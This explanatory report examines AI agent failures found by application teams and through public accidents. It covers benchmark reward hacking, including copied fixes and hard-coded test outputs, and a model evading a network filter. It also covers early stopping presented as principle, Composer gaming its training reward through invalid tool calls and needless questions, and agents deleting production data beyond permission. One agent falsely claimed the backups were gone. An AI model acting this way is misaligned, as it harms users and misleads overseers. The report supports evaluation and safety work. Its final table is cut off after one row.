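The judge's cost is often not the main obstacle to grading more runs. ProvenanceGuard cost about 1.1 cents per run, so 220,000 runs would cost roughly $2,400, though long agent sessions cost more. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. These cost about one thirty-seventh as much as LLM judges and were nearly as accurate, but were more easily biased. At a 1% false-positive rate, the team would also have to pay people to check 2,200 false flags from the 220,000 runs, which would take about 180 hours at five minutes each.

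Catching one case is also much easier than measuring how often the failure occurs. Even with ten confirmed cases, the true average for samples of that size could be anywhere from about 5 to 18. For a failure that occurs once in 2,800 replies, confirming ten cases would take about 35,000 graded replies.

Several small teams can identify a rare failure that none of them could identify alone, but only if they combine their results. Suppose 20 teams use the same model, and each grades 11,000 replies for a failure that occurs once in 59,000. Together they have a 95% chance of catching it. On average, though, about 17 of the 20 would find nothing, and the others would probably have a single odd trace each.

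## What have application teams' evaluations found?

Application teams have reported several behaviours found in their own evaluations. The best-documented come from Cursor, Cognition and Meta, which all run coding agents. Several of these behaviours are not clearly alignment failures, and in some cases the model's developer had already described something similar. But the companies' figures are sometimes much higher than a reader of the system cards would expect.

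### Looking up the answer

Cursor makes a code editor whose agents run on other labs' models or on its own model, Composer. It compares models partly on SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix.

The projects' programmers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent with web access may be able to find the fixes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens by having an auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the bug description and the full trace, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of runs, Opus found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's version history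 for the later change that fixed the bug. Cursor's copies of the projects still contained that history, though the benchmark's maintainers have since removed it from theirs. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that solved the bug.

Cursor then closed both routes. It deleted the version history before each run and blocked all web access except to a list of sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study, while Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The drops were mostly smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark with 300 problems in nine programming languages:

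| Model, at its highest effort setting listed | Open access | History and web sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models do this far more than older ones. The three versions of Opus fit that pattern, but Jain acknowledges that the two GPT models don't. Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings, because Composer competes with Opus and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own benchmark. But the sealed test lowered Composer's score more than any other model's, so the audit doesn't look like an attack on a rival.

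The score fell by much less than one might expect from the 63%. With open access, Opus 4.8 solved about 55% of the tasks by retrieving the fix and about 32% by working it out. If it still solved that 32% in the sealed test, it must also have worked out fixes for another 41% of the tasks, probably mostly for bugs it had looked up before. By this rough estimate, Opus could have worked out up to three quarters of the retrieved fixes on its own.

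So Opus could often do what the benchmark's designers intended. But looking up the answer may not have gone against anyone's instructions. Jain does not mention a rule against it, and an engineer who asks for a bug fix would usually be pleased to hear that one already exists. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, but the test computer had a newer version in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed it and searched for the fix, as a sensible engineer would. Most of the 63% therefore looks like a flaw in the test rather than an alignment failure.

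A few runs are harder to excuse. One agent obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests expected. Such code can pass the tests without properly fixing the bug, which no user would want. Jain doesn't report how common these cases were. Attempts of all kinds increased when Cursor prompted the model to keep working without stopping.

Anthropic had already disclosed part of this. Its system card for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the model, like earlier ones, sometimes recovered reference solutions from version history and other leftovers during training, but it gives no rate. The card also describes SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's finding that Opus copied a public fix in 57% of runs. Anthropic's score for Opus 4.8 on the benchmark was 69.2%, closer to Cursor's sealed score than to its open one.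 Anthropic's setup may already have limited web access, but the two setups may also differ in other ways. Cursor mainly added an estimate of how common the behaviour is when nothing prevents it.

Anthropic found a more serious version of this behavior while monitoring its own internal use. During evaluations, Opus 4.8 occasionally tried to get around a network filter that blocked certain websites, and sometimes succeeded. In one case it wrote "this is getting into evasion territory" in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Anthropic saw such attempts in less than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. This rate and Cursor's 57% aren't directly comparable, because Cursor's is a share of whole runs, but they suggest that a model can look things up often without often breaking through restrictions.

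### Work cut short

Cognition's agent, Devin, takes on whole software tasks, such as moving a company's code to a new system. Cognition had a few days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before adding it to Devin in September 2025. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reports that planning performance rose by 18% and end-to-end test scores by 12%, but also that the model behaved so differently that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. The scores alone would not have revealed this change in behavior.

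Cognition described the problems in a longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, concluded from the post that one model can't simply replace another in an existing scaffold. The main problem concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). According to Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much of its window it had used, and began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it approached the limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

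A wrong estimate of the remaining space seems to explain what Cognition called "context anxiety" without any actual anxiety. Cognition's workaround supports this explanation. The company enabled a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The model then had the same usable space as before but apparently acted as if it had much more, and it stopped taking shortcuts. Neither Marcu nor Nolan reports how often it had taken them before.

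Whether this shortcut is an alignment failure depends on why the model stops and what it tells the user. A later study, *Lost in Context* (2026), found that reasoning models sometimes have the skills to solve a problem but give up too early, partly because they can't accurately estimate how many tokens it will take. If a model stops because it misjudges whether it has room to finish, that is better described as inability, and it would count as a mistake under Shah and colleagues' test. But if the model then tells the user that the unfinished work is complete, that is an alignment failure, whatever made it stop.

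Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 (2025) covers some related behaviour. Internal testers submitted hundreds of observations, and Anthropic reports that the model could be too confident and not critical enough of its own code. It also says it had no evaluation that could reliably measure how common this was in real use. The sections on reward hacking and internal pilot use do not mention the model cutting work short near the context limit.

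Anthropic also encountered the behaviour in its own long coding runs, though it is unclear whether Anthropic or Cognition noticed it first. In March 2026, Anthropic explained that summarising the earlier conversation had not been enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 on task, so its engineers had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with written handover notes. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the resets had by then become "dead weight". Cognition's finding was accurate, but a team that had built its scaffold around it would soon have needed to check whether it still held.

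Newer models still stop early sometimes, perhaps for different reasons. Before Opus 4.8's release, pilot users complained that it asked unnecessary questions, stopped too soon and told people to go to bed. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. It cited reported evidence from Opus 4.8's internal activity that the model was aware of taking a shortcut when it stopped early and presented stopping as a matter of principle. If that evidence is sound, Opus 4.8's early stopping is closer to an alignment failure than Sonnet 4.5's was. An application team's traces would look much the same in both cases.

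Cognition still relies heavily on its staff to find such problems. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, says models have often done well on a benchmark and then failed when engineers tried to use them. The company has its best developers use each new model for a day of real work, and judges it by whether they would keep the code. When earlier models investigated faults in running software, they tended to report the first plausible cause and stop. Alberti says that Claude Fable 5 identified the root cause and reported what was still uncertain, and that it once worked productively for eight hours overnight. This is a customer's testimonial on Anthropic's marketing site, so it is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

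### Everyday misbehaviour at Meta

Cognition gave no rate for its finding. Meta measured rates across tens of thousands of runs, but for much more ordinary behaviour. Although Meta trains its own models, its engineers also use a coding assistant that can run on Claude. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this assistant, which thousands of developers use.

They began with several hundred runs that users had marked with a "dislike" button, and sorted the problems into three kinds: departing from the user's request, getting stuck in reasoning, and repeatedly failing to use a tool properly. For each kind, they wrote an LLM judge and required at least 80% of its flags to be correct. They then ran the judges on nearly 43,000 runs sampled at random from five weeks of use, and found at least one problem in 29% of them. The table splits departures from the request into two kinds and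 gives separate rates for two models.

| Behaviour | All sampled runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Repeated tool failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Making changes nobody asked for | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Repeating the same steps without progress | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

Up to a fifth of the flags could be false alarms. Nanda and colleagues give no figure for sensitivity, so the judges could also have missed many cases. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, belongs to the same family as the two agents in the table, so it might be more lenient. The comparison between the two agents is also valid only if engineers gave them similar work. Even so, the differences suggest that a newer model can follow instructions better but get stuck more often.

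The 29% isn't a rate of alignment failures, because it includes wrong tool arguments and endless loops, which are mostly signs of inability. The category for not following instructions covers both ignoring a user's constraint and explaining too much. In one of the clearer examples, a user told an agent to run a particular code-review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent gathered the changes and read the code itself. It ran the tool correctly after an automated reminder, so it had been able to do as the user asked.

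Some of these findings overlap with what Anthropic had disclosed. During internal testing of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic monitored about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code and reported that the model very rarely took security-sensitive actions that users hadn't explicitly asked for, such as pushing changes to an internal system. Meta's judges found unrequested changes in about one in 15 of the same model's runs. Both findings can be right, because Meta counted any unrequested edit, however harmless, and counted by run instead of by action. Still, a team that read "very rarely" in the system card could be surprised by how often it had to undo the model's edits.

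The reminders came from a system called Wink. While the coding agent works, a second model reads its trace every few steps. If it detects one of the listed problems, it adds a note, hidden from the user, telling the agent what to do differently. Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 91% of runs where Wink intervened once and 79% of those where it intervened more than once.

These recovery rates probably overstate Wink's benefit. If the first note fails, Wink often intervenes again, so the runs with a single intervention are partly selected for success. The rate across both groups is 85%. An LLM judge decided whether the agent had recovered, and some agents would have recovered without help.

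Comparisons with a control group show smaller effects. In one, the second model detected a problem in 15.1% of its checks when Wink could send notes, and in 18.6% when it could only watch. In a 15-day trial with half of live traffic, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. The improvements are modest, and Nanda and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to other companies.

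Some of the runs in which the agent failed to recover may be more interesting for alignment than the successes. The researchers read a random sample of these failed runs and found that the agent had ignored the note in 37% of them. An agent that ignores an explicit correction is less likely to have misunderstood the original request, though it may still be unable to do what the note says. The runs with ignored notes would be a good place for Meta to look for alignment failures, and there are far fewer of them than the 12,499 runs its judges flagged.

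### When the company also trains the model

Meta could see that tool calls failed, but not whether anything in the model's training had encouraged this. Cursor can investigate that for its Composer model, because it both trains the model and runs the product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor trains the model on live use. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and runs offline tests. If the tests show no serious decline, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

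Composer learned to exploit the rewards in at least two ways. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor initially discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt could bring. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other problem was that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking for clarification. This was harder to spot because asking is often desirable, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to the user's code, so a bad edit could lower its score but a question could not. Nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

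Both behaviours fit the definition of an alignment failure well. Composer could make valid tool calls and edit code, but it did something else because training had rewarded that. The model need not have had a plan. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Composer emitted broken calls. Cursor was the developer, so there was nobody else to disclose the problem first.

An outside team would probably have classified the same symptoms differently. Broken tool calls look like a lack of skill, and Meta's researchers put them in a separate category without asking whether the model could have avoided them. Needless questions, like those that Opus 4.8's pilot users complained about, look like excessive caution. Meta's tool failures and Opus's questions may have different causes from Composer's. Cursor could find the cause of Composer's symptoms because it knew which examples it had discarded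 and how it had calculated the reward, information that an application team buying access to a model doesn't have.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when a model fails to help them, so each attempt acts like a bug report. The argument is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for failures that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

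### Outside coding

Coding is a good place to look for failures because the users are engineers who can read the agent's work, automated tests check much of it, and the trace contains most of what the agent did. A customer who orders a coffee or asks for a refund can check much less.

In customer service, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a coffee brand's ordering agent. The agent's maker could act on this list at once, but it would be less useful to a lab because the defects can't all be counted as alignment failures. If an order confirmation doesn't match the cart, for instance, the model may have misreported the order, the prompt may have left out a step, or the cart software may have failed.

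Traces from hospitals and banks contain medical and financial records, so a team there could find a serious failure, fix its own product and still be unable to publish the trace that would let others recognise the problem. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how much these teams have found.

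## What do accidents in deployed applications show?

Some failures become public without any evaluation, because an agent destroys something and the owner complains. Since July 2025, several owners have reported that a coding agent deleted data they wanted to keep. Their accounts are fairly good evidence of which safeguards were missing, but much weaker evidence of why the models acted as they did, because the accounts rely heavily on what the agents wrote afterwards.

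### A code freeze at Replit

Replit's agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, spent about nine days building an app with it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SaaStr's account adds that he imposed a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

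The agent then wrote that nobody could undo the deletion, because it had "destroyed all database versions". This was false, and SaaStr recovered its data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception but reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have made up an answer.

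The most important missing safeguard was a separate database for live data. Replit used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze, so the only barrier was Lemkin's written instructions. According to its current documentation, Replit gives each published app its own production database.

This accident looks more like an alignment failure than the others described here, because obeying a freeze takes no skill. But the public accounts don't establish whether Lemkin's warnings were still in the model's input when it ran the commands.

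### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent in Cursor's code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

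1. The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a key that lets software act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the live database, and the recent backups seemed to disappear with it.

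The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. He treats the reply as a confession, but it is model output, written in answer to a question that implied fault. Anyone with the trace could check parts of it, such as whether the agent had read Railway's documentation before acting, but the trace is much less likely to show whether the agent really "guessed". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. An agent can be wrong even when it incriminates itself, as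 the Replit agent was about rollback.

Two safeguards were missing. First, the token was not restricted to managing web domains, the task Crane had created it for, and Crane did not know that it could delete data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest possible access, but says that narrower tokens existed and that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Second, a deletion through Railway's API took effect immediately, while a deletion through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

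Some later reports contain factual errors. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found an AWS key, but Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

The accounts also differ on how the agent got access to production, and this discrepancy matters more for judging the model. Freedom of the Press Foundation says that the developer gave the model access to the production environment, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that the agent "was allowed" such access. In Crane's account, the agent was working on a staging task and went looking for a key. If Crane is right, the agent sought access beyond what it had deliberately been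 given.

### Deletions that the agent reported

In two more recent cases, the agent told the developer about the damage before the developer seems to have noticed it.

The first, in July 2026, involved a hobby website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix the database's structure. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma wipes a temporary "shadow" database before using it for the comparison, and the agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The agent then wrote that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other copies. Antipov mentions no instruction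 that forbade the command. The setup lacked a separate test database and a requirement that a person approve destructive commands.

In the second case, in September, the developer gave a more careful instruction. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which the developer called the mirror.

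Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and, by the developer's reckoning, 48,218 to the live project. It also damaged the project's local version history, and there was no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

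The agent began its message by telling the developer, Craig, to stop and read because it had broken something. Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits which files a command can reach, but it does not work on Windows without an additional Linux layer. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and the developer's original Reddit post is gone.

Both cases look more like inability than misalignment. In each, the agent was trying to delete something disposable, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it knew what it was really deleting. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that similarly mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. The PocketOS agent may also have confused its target, if it really thought the volume belonged to staging. But that would not explain why it used a key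 from an unrelated file or deleted a volume without asking.

In October 2026 a Swedish television series lost its finished edit a few weeks before its premiere, and it is disputed whether an AI agent was involved. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relays a report by the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server. The broadcaster's programme director blamed the "human factor" and a failed backup, and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore notes that this denial does not quite rule out AI involvement. The case can't be classified because his report gives no model, instruction or command.

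### Was damage the detector?

These stories suggest that teams learn of the failures their evaluations miss when those failures cause damage. This seems right for PocketOS, where Crane's account mentions no warning before the database was gone. It is also roughly right for the hobby website and the mirror, where the agents raised the alarm only after the deletions.

At Replit, however, there were warning signs before the agent deleted the database. Gizmodo reports that the agent had created a fake algorithm to make the app appear to work. On day seven, the day before the deletion, it described its own behaviour as "lazy and deceptive". SaaStr also describes the agent repeatedly changing code during freezes. Lemkin had therefore found misbehaviour by using the product and reading its output. His warnings to the agent had not produced results, but within 72 hours of the database loss, Replit's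 chief executive had announced changes to the product.

Accidents also reveal only the failures that cause damage. If PocketOS's token had been unable to delete volumes, the agent could have made the same search and request and only received an error message. A list of accidents leaves out the failures that teams catch in testing, so it can't show how often evaluation works.

Most of these cases became known because the owner posted about them on social media, which is not a reliable way to reach the model's developer. In another case, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on Google's forum, complained about a deletion in Antigravity, Google's coding product, which was running Anthropic's model. The reply promised an internal investigation and recommended filing a bug report through Antigravity.

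### Could a test have caught them first?

With hindsight, it is easy to describe a test that would have caught each failure. The table compares an authority grader like the shoe shop's with a rehearsal on a disposable copy of the system.

| Incident | Authority grader | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably in time, because the agent had broken the freeze before | Uncertain, because the problems appeared over days of work |
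| PocketOS | Too late, unless it ran before each tool call | Only if the copy contained a stray token |
| Hobby website | Only with a rule that protected the live database | Probably, if the agent made the same mistake |
| Mirror | Too late, unless it inspected the script first | Yes, if the copy included the links |

Replit is the best case for evaluation. A simple program could have flagged every code change made during a freeze, without an LLM judge.

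At PocketOS, a grader that scored traces after the run would have recorded the loss but not prevented it. Depending on how its rule was worded, it might also have missed the deletion. The agent's "confession" quotes a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't requested. Git tracks versions of code, so a grader that applied this rule literally would have passed the deletion of a storage volume. A better criterion would be whether the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. That would have flagged the run even though Crane did not know what the credential could do.

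PocketOS could also have tested the agent on an imitation of Railway, with a mismatched credential and a planted token. It would have had to run this test many times. If the agent deleted the volume in one of every 50 runs, the team would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion.

To test for this failure, somebody would also have had to think of the situation. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it should have been impossible and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for a person to review. If the chief executive meant those tests, they didn't cover the agent that made the deletion, which belonged to another company and used an older part of the API.

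The mirror was a test environment, but its links led to live files. A dry run, which lists the files a script would delete without deleting them, would have listed about 55,000 files when the developer expected about 7,000. Even a test is only safe if the agent can't reach anything valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a case in which the test itself did the damage.

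### Permissions or behaviour?

Many people blame these accidents on whoever gave the agent too much access. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one commenter says that users should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file". InternetUA reports a similar reaction to the mirror case on Reddit, where a bot that summarised more than 1,400 replies concluded that the developer had neglected basic good practice. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He argues that written rules are only advisory for a model, so the limits have to be built into tokens and APIs.

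The strongest argument for this view is that such limits work whatever causes the accident. A 48-hour undo would have protected PocketOS from a misaligned agent, a confused agent or a tired engineer.

But broad permissions explain why the damage was so large, not why the agent tried to delete anything. Abdelwahab notes that customers' automated scripts had long relied on the same API to carry out requests immediately. A script deletes a volume because somebody wrote that step. The PocketOS agent, he writes, "wasn't told to delete a database", and it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Its search for a key resembles the "persistence" that Anthropic described in October 2026, in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions whether Anthropic examined the trace.

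Tighter permissions also have limits. The hobby developer wanted the agent to change the live database, so read-only access would have prevented some of the intended work. Restricting one token helps less if an agent will search for another.

At PocketOS, the database would have survived if the token had been narrower or the agent more cautious. The participants have reasons to stress one cause over the other. Railway hosts data for customers who use many agents, while Crane had contacted lawyers and his own files had contained the token. To apportion the blame, someone would have to re-run the task with different models and permissions, and none of these accounts mentions such a test.

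Permissions are probably the better place to start preventing damage, because a team can change them today but can't retrain the model. Tighter permissions can still leave the model's behaviour visible. If the token had been narrower, PocketOS's trace could still have contained the search for a key, the delete request and Railway's refusal. That would have been nearly as informative about the model as the actual deletion, with much less damage. A team that tightens its agent's permissions should therefore also review the requests that the new limits block.

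### What incident collections can show

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that links its entries to press reports. Its numbering had reached nearly 1,700 by September 2026, but not every incident is an alignment failure. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a police officer who misused a licence-plate reader to track a woman.

The database's entries are only as reliable as the reports they cite. Its *Railway API* page lists three reports on the PocketOS deletion, its *SaaStr* page lists five on Replit's, and both describe the events as having "reportedly" happened. The number of reports can overstate the number of independent sources, since much of the PocketOS coverage relies on Crane's post. Some of that coverage also added errors. Crane published the delete command and the agent's reply, but not the full trace, which an outsider would need to judge the model's part in the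 failure.

Collections also don't show how many agent sessions the reported accidents came from. Ten deletions would be alarming in 10,000 sessions, but much less so in 100 million. In the mirror case, we do know that one of eleven tasks failed. But the developer posted because of that failure, and people whose tasks all went well had no reason to post.

The press also prefers failures that make good stories, such as a nine-second deletion followed by a written "confession". If the shoe shop's agent falsely confirmed $60 refunds hundreds of times a month, probably only the customers would care. Incident collections therefore probably overrepresent sudden, visible damage relative to small, recurring failures.

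Larger counts don't solve these problems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The figure is only a starting point for investigation until someone traces each case to its original source and removes duplicates, software faults and disputed cases like the Swedish series.

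Application teams can still use incidents as ideas for test cases. A team that has read about PocketOS and the mirror could plant an unrelated credential in a staging environment, or put a link to protected files inside a folder that the agent has to clean up. The team would know the total number of runs, which the incident reports leave out, so it could calculate how often its own agent uses the credential or follows the link.

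## How can a team tell whether the model is at fault?

A model developer can act on a finding only if the cause lies at least partly in the model. It can retrain the model, but it can't rewrite a shop's instructions or the error messages of the shop's refund tool. Often the model is only part of the cause, because many failures require both a weakness in the model and something in the scaffold that exposes it.

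Suppose the shoe shop switched to a new model last month and rewrote its refund tool in the same week. Since then, its agent has begun to split refunds, such as refunding the $140 boots in two payments of $70. Every new trace involves both changes, so the team can't tell which one is responsible by reading more traces. It has to rerun the agent, changing one thing at a time.

### From a trace to an experiment

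1. Find the step that decided the outcome. In the boots refund, this is probably the first request for $70, right after the error.
2. Restore the conversation and the order records to the moment before that step, connect a dummy payment system, and let the agent continue. Do this many times and count the split refunds.
3. Change or remove one part of the scaffold, such as the wording of the error, and count again.
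4. Put the scaffold back, change the model, and count again.
5. Cut away everything the failure doesn't depend on, until only the smallest case that still fails is left.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for such reruns, using the example of a support agent that wrongly issues a refund. The agent usually decides to pay at an earlier step than the one that sends the money. But rerunning from an early step can make that step seem important when it is irrelevant, because the agent also gets a fresh chance at every later step. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still clearly changes how often the run fails. If the shop's agent splits only 24% of refunds when it decides again after the error, but nearly always sends the second $70 once the first has gone through, then by this rule it made the decision right after the error. Shah tested the method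 on artificial runs with a known cause, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

The team also needs to rerun the case with nothing changed. At a failure rate of 24%, a single rerun would come out clean about three times in four. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into their measure of a repair:

effect of a repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after replaying the original action

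The test used 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online retailer, all failures from which the agents rarely recovered unaided. A model read each failed run and could replace one action. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but every model failed to repair the same five runs. A successful repair doesn't necessarily address the original cause, because a well-chosen late action can sometimes rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

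Restoring the earlier state exactly can be difficult. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same save always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They diverged because the save left out the position of the random number generator. None of these differences changed the final score, and the experiment used a fixed program instead of a model, so the practical harm is unclear. Still, a team should compare its reruns with the original run, not only with each other.

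Removing part of a conversation also shortens it, which can itself change the model's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore suggest replacing the removed part with neutral text of the same length. The apparent speaker can also matter. They cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when the same words appeared under another role, such as user or tool, than when they appeared as the model's own thought.

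### Two models and two scaffolds

At the shoe shop, scaffold A contains the new refund tool, which returns the error "amount above limit". Scaffold B adds "ask a human to approve this refund" to the error. Both scaffolds contain the standing instruction to pass refunds above $100 to a human. The team reruns the boots refund 50 times with each combination of model and scaffold. The table gives two invented sets of results, with a 95% range for each failure rate.

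| Model | Scaffold | Failures if the new model is the cause | Failures if the new model and scaffold A interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | A | 12 (14–37%) | 12 (14–37%) |
| New | B | 11 (13–35%) | 0 (0–7%) |
| Old | A | 1 (0–10%) | 1 (0–10%) |
| Old | B | 0 (0–7%) | 0 (0–7%) |

The new model shows the behaviour in both scaffolds, failing 12 times in A and 11 times in B. The old model received the same instructions and errors but almost always asked a human, failing once in A and never in B. In scaffold A, the new model's failure rate is probably between 9 and 36 points higher than the old model's. The scaffold may still have some effect, because with 50 reruns of each combination, the new model's failure rate could be up to about 18 points higher in A than in B.

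With failure counts of 12, 0, 1 and 0, the new model fails only when the error is terse. If the scaffold made no difference to the new model, all 12 failures would occur with the terse error in only about one in 4,000 such experiments. The shop can fix its product today by rewording the error. It should still report the failure to the developer, because the instruction to involve a human was present throughout and other customers' tools probably return terse errors too.

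If each model had failed about 12 times in each scaffold, the team should look first at what the scaffolds share, such as an ambiguous instruction. The model could still be at fault, since two models from one lab can have the same weakness. Adding a third row for a model from another lab would help check for this.

The old model continues a conversation that the new model began, so these counts compare only the two models' decisions at that point. To compare whole conversations, the team would have to start from the customer's first message, but split refunds are much rarer in those runs, and 50 reruns might contain none. The team also can't use the counts to distinguish an alignment failure from a lack of ability, because a model that misunderstood the $100 rule would also fail in both scaffolds.

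Once the team knows which combination fails, it can shrink the case. It might remove the instructions on tone, then the small talk, then the customer's name and address, and keep each cut if the failure rate stays roughly the same. A small case is easier for a developer to run and doesn't need to contain personal data. But a team that tries many cuts with a few reruns each will sometimes keep one that does change the failure rate, so it should test the final version with fresh reruns. A very short case may also look more like a test to the model.

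### How real models and scaffolds combine

Interactions like the one in the right-hand column do occur with real products, at least in task performance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models in four widely used scaffolds. On 45 coding tasks, their results include this two-by-two table:

| Share of attempts that solved the task | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
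| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
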